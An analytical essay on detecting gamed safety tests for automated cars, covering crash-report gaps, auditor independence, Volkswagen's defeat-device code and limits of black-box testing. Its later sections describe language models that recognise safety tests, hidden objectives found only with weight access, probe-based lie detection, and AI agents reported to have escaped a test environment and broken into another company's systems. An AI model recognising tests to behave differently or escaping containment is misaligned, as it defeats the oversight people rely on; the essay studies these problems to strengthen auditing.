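The clearest case of a misleading crash report is Cruise's report on its San Francisco accident of 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although its employees already knew about it.

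California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, after officials saw the full video. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

The fines were small for a company backed by General Motors, but Teoh and colleagues count the crash as one of two that were enough to end an automated driving programme. That supports the argument that a company has much to lose by hiding a danger. The concealment also failed within weeks. But the crash caused a conspicuous injury on a city street, with police and witnesses, and the officials knew which video to ask for.

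Most gaps in crash reports are less dramatic and may be innocent. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts of more than 2,400 crashes and compared its readings with the boxes companies filled in on the same forms. At least 18 of 241 accounts of injury crashes did not mention the injury, and at least 20 of 112 accounts of crashes with an inflated airbag did not mention the airbag. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model concluded this from the written account in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe their own crashes. Some of the mismatch could be the model's error, but a researcher relying on the accounts would face the same problem.

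Late reports have mostly involved driver-assistance systems. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted reports "several months or more" after the crashes. The rules at the time generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that the fault had been fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). In October NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the late reports in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

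A company may also not know about a crash, and its duty to report begins only when it receives notice, from any source. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators called. Ford had designed its collection of data from cars to evaluate its system, not to detect crashes. Senator Markey's office noted in a 2026 letter to Tesla that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to the company. The worst crashes may therefore be the most likely to go uncounted.

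Robotaxi companies run and constantly monitor their own fleets, so they are much less likely to miss a crash. Missed crashes are a bigger problem for automated cars that private owners will buy.

### How soon a gamed test would show, and after how much harm

Crash records can show that a car performs worse than expected, but an investigation is needed to establish whether its maker gamed a test. Comparison with human drivers is also a poor way to detect a decline in safety at a company as far ahead of them as Waymo. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes doubled, it would still be about 64 per cent below the human rate. A better check would compare the cars with their own earlier record or with what the maker claimed in its safety case.

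The next table gives the distance a fleet must cover before a doubled crash rate has about an 80 per cent chance of standing out from ordinary variation. In every row, the fleet would have had about 18 crashes by then, nine more than at the normal rate.

| What doubles | Normal rate per million miles | Distance needed | Time for 4,000 cars | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 0.67 (Waymo) | 13 million miles | 3 weeks | 2.6 years |
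| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 0.026 (Waymo) | 350 million miles | 20 months | 67 years |
| Fatal crashes | 0.022 (human drivers in Waymo's areas) | 410 million miles | 2 years | 78 years |

The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the company reports every crash, that the software stays the same throughout and that the normal rate is known exactly. Waymo's normal rate for pedestrian crashes is based on only seven crashes. Waymo's total count of injury crashes would not reveal such a fault either, because seven extra pedestrian crashes would raise it from about 182 to 189.

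In a large fleet, crash records would quickly expose a test that hid poor driving in everyday traffic, whether the maker had tuned the car to the test or programmed it to recognise when it was being tested. They would be slow to expose a fault limited to rare conditions, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road, and several people might die first. In a small fleet, they would expose almost nothing in time. Crash records might never reveal falsified test records if the cars were sound anyway, as most of Daihatsu's turned out to be.

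Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cheating much faster than crash records would expose a gamed driving test, because a car emits nitrogen oxides on every kilometre and the engineers measuring them did not have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

Investigators with full access can learn a great deal from a single crash, as in Tempe, where they found the flaw in Uber's software after one death. But they may not recognise the first crash as a sign of a wider fault, and the regulator takes time to act. Crash reports prompted NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to detect when poor visibility had impaired it and failed to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows that this stage of the inquiry, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, lasted from October 2024 to March 2026.

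### What the raw data would add

Independent access to a company's driving logs would shorten these times, partly by supplying mileage for each set of conditions. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, 41 per cent happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. They could not tell whether Waymo's cars were worse at night or drove more at night, because nobody had published mileage by time of day. The same missing data would hide a gamed night-time test.

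The logs also record near misses, which are far more frequent than crashes. Suppose there are 100 close calls with pedestrians for each injury, and the two rise and fall together. The distance needed to notice a doubling would then fall from 350 million miles to 3.5 million, which is less than a week's driving for a fleet of 4,000 and about eight months for a fleet of 100. The York post recommends using near misses for this reason but warns that the estimates depend on assumptions that need separate evidence. For example, a car might have few close calls with pedestrians because it brakes early for those it detects, but still hit the rare one it doesn't detect.

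Outsiders would have to define a near miss themselves, because a company could lower its count by changing the definition. They would also have to compare the logs with records the company does not control, in case it had deleted or withheld any logs. Police and hospital records would work for serious crashes, and insurance claims would help with minor ones, since the injured person or the other driver usually files them. The insurer Swiss Re has already worked with Waymo to study claims from 25 million of the company's miles, and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

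## Whether checkers stay independent when the maker pays them

If a company chooses and pays the outsiders who test its cars or compare its driving logs with police records, a strict checker can expect to lose the contract to a lenient one. Suppose a test house makes $200,000 a year in profit from a carmaker and would lose the account if it failed the company's new model. If the model deserved to fail, an honest report would benefit pedestrians who never hear about it, but the test house would lose that profit.

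A checker can protect its income without lying, for example by accepting the maker's choice of test conditions or passing a car on a doubtful result. The best measurements of how much payment matters come from factory pollution audits in India and from garages that test car exhausts, where researchers could compare the paid checkers' reports with measurements made by others.

### The Gujarat experiment

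In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under a scheme the state's High Court set up in 1996, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

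Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did not stop auditors from filing false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

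Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. The other half went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
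- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. For particulates, such as dust and soot, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

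At plants under the new arrangement, that share was about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. These auditors still reported more than twice as many particulate readings just below the limit as the colleges did, so some false reporting continued.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest firms.

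About six months after the last audits, a survey found that plants in the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

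Every plant in the new arrangement received all four parts, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show which part had the most effect. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and without assignment, they could still win business by being known as lenient. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A government that only moved carmakers' test fees into a central pool could not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

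Duflo and colleagues also warned that over a longer period the colleges might collude with the auditors. The study had another limitation: auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters harder on the day. An honest auditor would then accurately record lower emissions than usual, as California's state-funded laboratory did with Volkswagen's cars.

### Garages that test exhausts

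Many governments let private garages run compulsory emissions tests, and drivers choose which garage to visit. Drivers usually want a pass more than an accurate reading, since other people breathe most of the pollution.

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied how being paid by the customer affected vehicle inspectors in California. State officials also inspected about 2,500 cars a year at the roadside, chosen at random and with no consequences for the driver. Comparing similar cars, he found that private garages failed about 20 per cent, while state officials failed about 40 per cent. However, new-car dealers failed recent models as often as state officials did. Warranties covered the repairs, so a failure cost the customer little.

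Inspection garages could earn money by repairing the cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be strict. But in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car last time than to one that had failed it. Over the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

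Competition can make inspectors more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, which fixed the price of a test so that stations could not compete on price. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. That is about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Nearby rivals had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, which suggests that fear of losing customers caused the leniency.

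The effect also depended on how easy the test was to manipulate. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete. New York allowed two incomplete checks for models from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer models. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A test that is hard to manipulate can therefore limit the damage a lenient checker does. Most tests of automated driving leave more to the tester's judgement, especially when the tester has to assess a maker's safety case.

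Stricter limits alone may not help if inspectors can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The largest effect of competition comes from Chile, where the government decides how many inspection stations each area may have. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) follows 13 local markets that the government opened to new competitors. Among cars at least ten years old, the chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Measured air pollution in these areas rose by about 20 per cent. State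 agents were already making unannounced visits to the stations, and the government rotated the agents to prevent close ties with the owners.

The increase was greatest where there had been only one station. This may explain why the US estimates are so small, since most American garages already had many competitors and may already have been lenient.

Drivers in Chile paid the station whether or not it had a rival. Having customers pay therefore seems to do less harm when they cannot go elsewhere. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single station, under a government concession that it could lose for misconduct. Where that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and charging drivers who want to switch.

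They found no evidence that the more lenient inspections led to more road accidents, although pass rates also rose on the safety part of the inspection. One explanation they offer is that drivers learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Passengers in a robotaxi would not be told about the fault.

Carmakers could put more pressure on a test house than drivers can put on a garage, because a single carmaker may account for much of the test house's income. But a large test house also has a reputation to protect with its other clients. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep checkers honest in a market with only a few firms, but note that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

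### How Boeing's employees checked the 737 Max

Congress encouraged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees and consultants, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing selected and paid some of its own engineers to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the rules. Delegation had practical advantages because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft and the FAA had too few specialists to do all the work itself.

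The 737 Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In both fatal crashes, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the simulator result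 and did not report it.

During development, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. As a result, manuals and training materials for US airlines did not mention MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

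The committee's staff also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing already controlled these employees' pay and careers, so it did not need to threaten to hire a different checker, as a factory in Gujarat could. Rules that stop a maker from shopping for a lenient checker would not solve this problem.

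The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. Both had suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The staff thought this made matters worse, because rules that a dangerous aircraft could satisfy were defective. If the certification did comply, the aircraft had passed verification but failed validation. Even under those rules, honest engineers in the same jobs could at least have told the FAA about the ten-second result.

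In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, although under the U.S. Code a manufacturer may appoint someone conditionally for up to 30 days while the FAA decides. The law also made it illegal to put undue pressure on these employees or give them unrelated work that interferes with their duties. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the law barred the FAA from delegating the approval of key safety features until the FAA itself has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

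According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, manufacturers have had to investigate allegations of interference and report the results to the FAA since 2022, and the employees may speak to FAA officials at any time. However, the manufacturer still employs them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first.

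### The test houses European carmakers choose

In the European Union, test houses, officially called technical services, usually carry out or witness type-approval tests, and they can do the same for driverless vehicles. Many are private companies, such as Germany's TÜV firms and UTAC in France.

Before the Volkswagen scandal, a carmaker could apply for approval in any EU country, choose any test house that country's authority had designated, and pay it directly. Approval in one country was valid in all the others. Carmakers could therefore look for a lenient authority as well as a lenient test house, and authorities had reason to worry about losing applicants.

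In January 2016 the European Commission proposed ending the direct payments because the financial link could compromise the independence of testing. Governments would have collected the fees from makers instead. This would have resembled the central pool in Gujarat, except that makers would still have had some choice over where to apply.

The final law, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020 and does not include the new payment system. It requires test houses to be free from financial pressure that could influence their judgement, but makers can still choose and pay them. The law concentrates on supervising the test houses and rechecking the cars:

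- An authority may designate a test house for no more than five years at a time, and officials from other EU countries and the Commission can take part in the assessment.
- Each country must check cars already on the market. The minimum is one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with at least five checks in total, and a fifth of them must cover emissions.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

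Checks on cars already on the market could catch a maker that gives the test house a specially prepared car, as Daihatsu did in Japan. But a country that registers 2.8 million new vehicles a year need make only 70 checks, including 14 on emissions, spread across all makers' models. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated one reading in five, and each recheck directly tested an auditor's honesty. A European market check tests the car, so a bad result might reveal a lenient test house only after further investigation.

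### What a better arrangement would look like

The main arrangements differ in who chooses the checker, who pays and who rechecks the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
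| Chilean area with one station | The government, through a concession | The driver | State agents on unannounced visits |
| US aircraft since 2020 | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | The FAA |
| EU type approval | The maker, from designated test houses | The maker | National authorities and the Commission, on cars already on the market |

For automated driving, a regulator could charge every maker a fee, pay the checkers from the pooled money and assign a checker to each maker. The fee would cost makers no more than paying the checkers directly, if the checkers did the same work. NASA already funds its checkers centrally. Pooling the fees would do little to keep checkers independent if makers could still choose them, because lenient checkers would get more work and so more of the money.

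Assignments would have to last longer than they did in Gujarat's experiment, which reallocated auditors each year. An auditor can measure a factory's waste water in a day, but a team might need months to understand a driving system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where checkers must do a lot of work to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. A longer assignment also gives the checker and the maker more time to become friendly, so the regulator would still need to rotate the teams eventually.

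Rechecks would also be needed, because an assigned checker could still take a bribe or do careless work. A second team could repeat a random share of the tests without knowing the first team's results. Suppose a checker gains *V* by passing an unsafe car, a second team rechecks the work with probability *p*, a recheck exposes the false pass with probability *d*, and the checker then loses *L* in fines and future work. Honesty pays if

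*p* × *d* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose the test house in the first example gains $200,000 from a false pass. If the regulator rechecks one report in five and a recheck detects a false pass half the time, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the regulator rechecks only one report in 50, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, which could be more than a small test house is worth.

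Rechecking a driving test is harder than rechecking a pollution reading. An automated car can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, so a disagreement between two teams does not prove that either was dishonest. The regulator would need to compare many results from each checker and look for a consistent bias towards passing. It would also need the second team to choose some of its own test conditions, in case the maker had tuned the car to the published ones.

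Regulators could also publish each checker's record, but carmakers could then use the records to find the most lenient test house. Hubbard noted that California's regulators did not publish garages' failure rates. Drivers who wanted an easy pass could have used those rates to choose a garage. It would be safer to publish the records once makers can no longer choose their checkers. The most useful figure would be how often rechecks contradict a checker's results, because a high pass rate may only mean that the checker tested good cars.

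These changes would cost money. In Gujarat, the central pool paid auditors nearly twice the usual price for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole reform, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, cost about $1,300 extra per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They called these figures tentative. The same calculation would be hard to make for a rare crash that a stricter test might prevent.

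A checker without competitors may also work more slowly. When a rival station opened in Chile, inspections at existing stations took an average of 26 per cent less time, but Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether the stations had become more efficient or less careful. Slow checkers would add to the delays in software fixes that worry supporters of self-certification. Congress addressed a similar problem in aircraft certification with 30-day conditional appointments, which let work continue while the FAA considers a manufacturer's choice.

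The supply of qualified people may be the most serious constraint. Many engineers who understand automated driving systems learned about them at the companies that build them, and many could earn more by going back. A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to the industry would have few people left to assign. Engineering firms have similar ties, as IAV did with Volkswagen.

Universities could do some of the rechecking, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but they also take money from the industry. The University of Michigan's Mcity, for example, has had carmakers among its paying members. Regulators could require checkers to disclose such payments and could avoid assigning them to the companies that paid them. They could also bar a maker from hiring its checkers for some years afterwards, a restriction Volkswagen accepted for its compliance monitor. A long ban would weaken the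 temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage some of the few qualified engineers from becoming checkers.

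## How much access outside checkers need

Even if a regulator assigns the checkers and pays them from a central pool, they can judge only what they can see. California's emissions laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but its staff had only the car and its exhaust to examine. Checkers would need makers of automated cars to give them far more than that to expose some kinds of gaming, but much less to expose others.

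### Three levels of access

With behaviour-only (black-box) access, checkers see only what the car does. Records access adds the maker's logs and documents, such as sensor recordings and test reports. Assessors under the UL 4600 standard, who read the safety case and its evidence, have this kind of access. Full (white-box) access adds the code, the trained models and the training data.

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the middle category of access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers the logs and settings of a system in use. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it covers limited access to a model's internal signals. The difference matters for driving because a company could share some of its neural network's internal signals without handing over the network.

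| Form of gaming | Behaviour only | With logs and documents | With code, models and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recognition | Driving differs between track and road, but the cause stays unknown | Logs may show where the difference arises | A hand-written routine is visible, but a learned one may not be |
| Tuning to the test | The car does worse on unseen scenarios | Development records show how often engineers ran each test | Training data may contain the test scenarios |
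| Choosing easy conditions | Visible only if checkers test in other conditions | Test conditions differ from those in service | Adds little |
| Falsified records | Visible only if checkers repeat the test | Raw recordings contradict the report | Adds little |

Access to code would not have exposed Daihatsu, which altered the doors of its test cars. But checkers who can only observe a vehicle's behaviour can still learn a lot if they choose the test conditions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for spotting a suspicious change in emission controls through vehicle tests alone, using the Mercedes-Benz C-Class as the example.

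Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how far inside the model it could see. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's genuine response to a different query. A carmaker would do something similar by submitting the recording of one test run as the record of another.

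The auditors' scores are on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08 on average, and seeing the model's inner layers added another 0.11. Even then, the average was only about 0.69.

Inside access mattered much less when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Auditors could estimate the difference from the model's outputs, so extra queries helped them more than inside access did. Similarly, a checker who wants to know how often a car brakes too late mostly needs more test runs. The audited models in these two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the figures themselves are weak evidence about driving systems.

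Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A team that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### What researchers found in the engine software

Outsiders with access to code can find a hidden test-recognising routine quickly if engineers wrote it as ordinary software. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software in an engine control unit that Bosch made for Volkswagen, Fiat and other carmakers. They didn't need the carmakers' cooperation. They downloaded official software files from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and got others from enthusiasts who modify engines. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's design documents, which the team checked against the code.

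Felix Domke, a member of the team, had found the test-detecting function in the software of his own Volkswagen Sharan. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he said he confirmed it by driving the car through the test cycle and logging the data.

Bosch called the function the "acoustic condition" in its documents. It tracked the time since the car had started moving and the distance it had covered. For each official test cycle, the software stored an upper and a lower limit on how far the car should have travelled at any moment. As long as the distance stayed within the limits for at least one cycle, the software treated the car as under test. Once the distance had fallen outside the limits for every cycle, the software switched to its settings for normal driving. Some versions stored ten pairs of limits and closely matched the European and American cycles.

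The team then wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for the same design in other software. It searched for places where the code read two stored curves at the same time and checked whether a third value lay between them. It then compared the curves with the published test cycles. The method did not depend on the names engineers had chosen, so calling the function "acoustic" did not hide it.

CurveDiff finished analysing 924 of 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of a control unit's software. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, and in 333 of those at least one test profile was active. Analysis took less than two minutes per image on average. Four images also contained the steering-wheel check, all dated December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen.

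Contag and colleagues looked for the same curves in the Fiat 500X and found none. In Bosch's documents, they discovered a simpler device that relied on a timer. The software had two sets of rules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of an emissions test, only the "real driving" rules applied, and the car cleaned the trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, but the timer could work without detecting one.

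CurveDiff could therefore find only devices built like Volkswagen's. The team acknowledged that a maker could check speed or torque instead of distance, or spread the check across several functions. They also began searching after Volkswagen had confessed, so they knew what to look for.

The researchers found no evidence that the carmakers had written any of the control unit's code. They concluded that Bosch had probably created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had enabled them by choosing the stored values. A checker who could inspect only the carmaker's own work might have seen a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Automated cars also contain many parts from suppliers, so a right to inspect code needs to cover suppliers' code too.

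### Software that learned to drive

CurveDiff worked because a person had written a rule for recognising a test and regulators had published the schedule that the rule described. A learned driving system may have no such rule, and its tests may have no published schedule. If a neural network responds differently on a proving ground, the difference may lie in millions of weights that also handle ordinary tasks, such as recognising kerbs, with no line of code that identifies a test. Checkers could still search the hand-written software around the network for a separate routine that recognises tests.

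Checkers with access to the network could compare its internal signals on the track and on the road. Suppose they collect 200 approaches to a pedestrian on a track and 200 on ordinary streets, matched for speed, distance and light. They log when the network first detects the person and when it outputs a braking command. If it detects people equally early in both places but outputs the command 0.3 seconds later on the street, the delay arises after detection, in the decision to brake. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 4 metres in that time. If response times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 seconds, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A checker who could observe only the car's behaviour would see the late braking but could not tell which stage caused it.

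Such a gap does not prove gaming, because real pedestrians hesitate and turn back, and a careful driving system may wait a little longer for them than for a dummy that walks in a straight line. The network will also detect that a track looks different from a street, which is harmless unless it changes how the car drives. With full access, checkers could replay a street recording through the network, replace the background with the track's and see whether the response changes. They should start each replay where the recording starts. Li and colleagues warn that a driving system can pass a manoeuvre when tested from the beginning but fail it when the test starts partway through, and most of the systems they tested were inconsistent in this way.

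Checkers could also train a second network, called a probe, to read the internal signals and flag suspicious behaviour. Goyal and colleagues tried this on lies generated by four large language models. With full access and as much data as possible, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often made the score on other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. A probe trained to detect one form of test recognition might therefore miss a new one.

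### How many tests a rare fault needs

If a car misbehaves only under a rare trigger, checkers who can only observe it need more tests the rarer the trigger is. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share ε of tests, independently each time. The chance that *m* tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)^*m*.

If each test has a small chance ε of meeting the trigger, a tester needs about ln 20 / ε tests, or roughly 3/ε, for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. The table uses an assumed five minutes for each test on a track.

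| How often the trigger occurs in tests | Tests needed | Time needed without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 104 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 28 years |

Simulation is much faster, but it helps only if the simulator can produce the trigger. The table also assumes that the car always misbehaves when it meets the trigger. If it misbehaved only half the time, the tester would need twice as many tests.

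Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turned this problem into a set of formal limits. The analysis assumes that a model has a hidden state that is either on or off. When it is off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The state is on in at most a share ε of tests and in at least a share δ of real use. The tester sees only outputs and cannot sample from real use. If *L* is the difference in average harm between the two states, any estimate of the model's real risk has, in the worse of two cases (a safe model and an unsafe one), an expected error of at least

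(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*.

Srivastava gives one example of a car that testers rarely try in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose it snows in 1 in 10,000 tests and on 20 per cent of the owner's trips, and snow raises the chance of a failure on a trip by 50 percentage points. The owner's overall risk is then 10 percentage points higher than with a safe car. After 1,000 tests, no method of estimating that risk could guarantee an average error below about 2.3 percentage points.

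Volkswagen's software is the extreme case because ordinary driving never occurred in the official test. ε was therefore zero, and the formula gives the same error after one run on the rollers as after a million. The West Virginia engineers avoided this limit by measuring emissions on the road.

Testers can seek out particular conditions, such as snow, so Srivastava considers testers who choose each test based on earlier results. Srivastava shows that this does not help in the worst case, when the triggers are scattered at random among all possible situations. In another construction, only someone with a secret key can produce the trigger, and no feasible amount of outside testing would find it. Srivastava built these models to be as hard to test as possible, and cautions that ordinary trained models need not behave like them. A routine that recognises tests should be easier to find than a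 random trigger. It has to respond to something that distinguishes a test from ordinary driving, such as the dummy or the location, and testers can vary these one at a time.

If a tester can read the hidden state with a probe, the number of samples needed does not depend on how rare the trigger is. If the probe is right nine times out of ten in both states, about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from tests are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. But this result assumes that the tester also has samples from real use, which the outside tester lacks. Part of the advantage comes from those samples, and collecting them does not require access to the code.

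### Language models that recognise safety tests

Some commentators compare Volkswagen's software with language models that can tell when someone is testing their safety. *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched*, by kellenbetts, cites research that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026 about one of its own models. The researchers examined the model's internal signals and found signs that it was treating the situation as a test in 7.6 per cent of the turns in their behavioural tests, often without mentioning it. A defeat device both recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response, and this figure does not show that the model would behave worse outside a test. But it does mean that testers cannot rely on a model's answers to reveal whether it has recognised the test.

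The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, whereas Anthropic's model learned to recognise tests in training without anyone having to program it to. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Have a Volkswagen Problem* distinguishes developers who tune a model to hide its abilities from models that learn to do so on their own. A whistleblower could expose the developers, but might know nothing about what a model had learned. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. What the auditors find will depend on their access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only outside inquiry was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues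 report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### Whether the tested version is the one on the road

A checker's findings apply to the software the car was running when it was tested. Robotaxi companies can change that software remotely, so the car on the street may soon be running a different version. Volkswagen used a service update to make its cars better at recognising tests, and an update could do the same for an automated car.

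*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this problem configuration drift. It can happen even when the underlying model hasn't changed, because a new setting or a relaxed filter can change how the whole system behaves. In 73 of the 406 engine software images with a potential defeat device, Contag and colleagues found the test profiles in the code but none of them active. A maker could have switched them on by changing stored values, without changing the program. A version check therefore has to cover the settings, and for a robotaxi also the map and the network's weights.

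To confirm that robotaxis in service run the same software as the tested car, a checker can compute a cryptographic hash of everything installed on the tested car. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the files. The checker can then take robotaxis from service at random, copy their software and compute the hash again. Comparing version numbers is not enough, because the maker assigns them. The checker also should not ask the car to report its own hash, since software designed to cheat could report the approved one. If 5 per cent of a large fleet ran different software, inspecting 60 randomly chosen cars would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one car that did.

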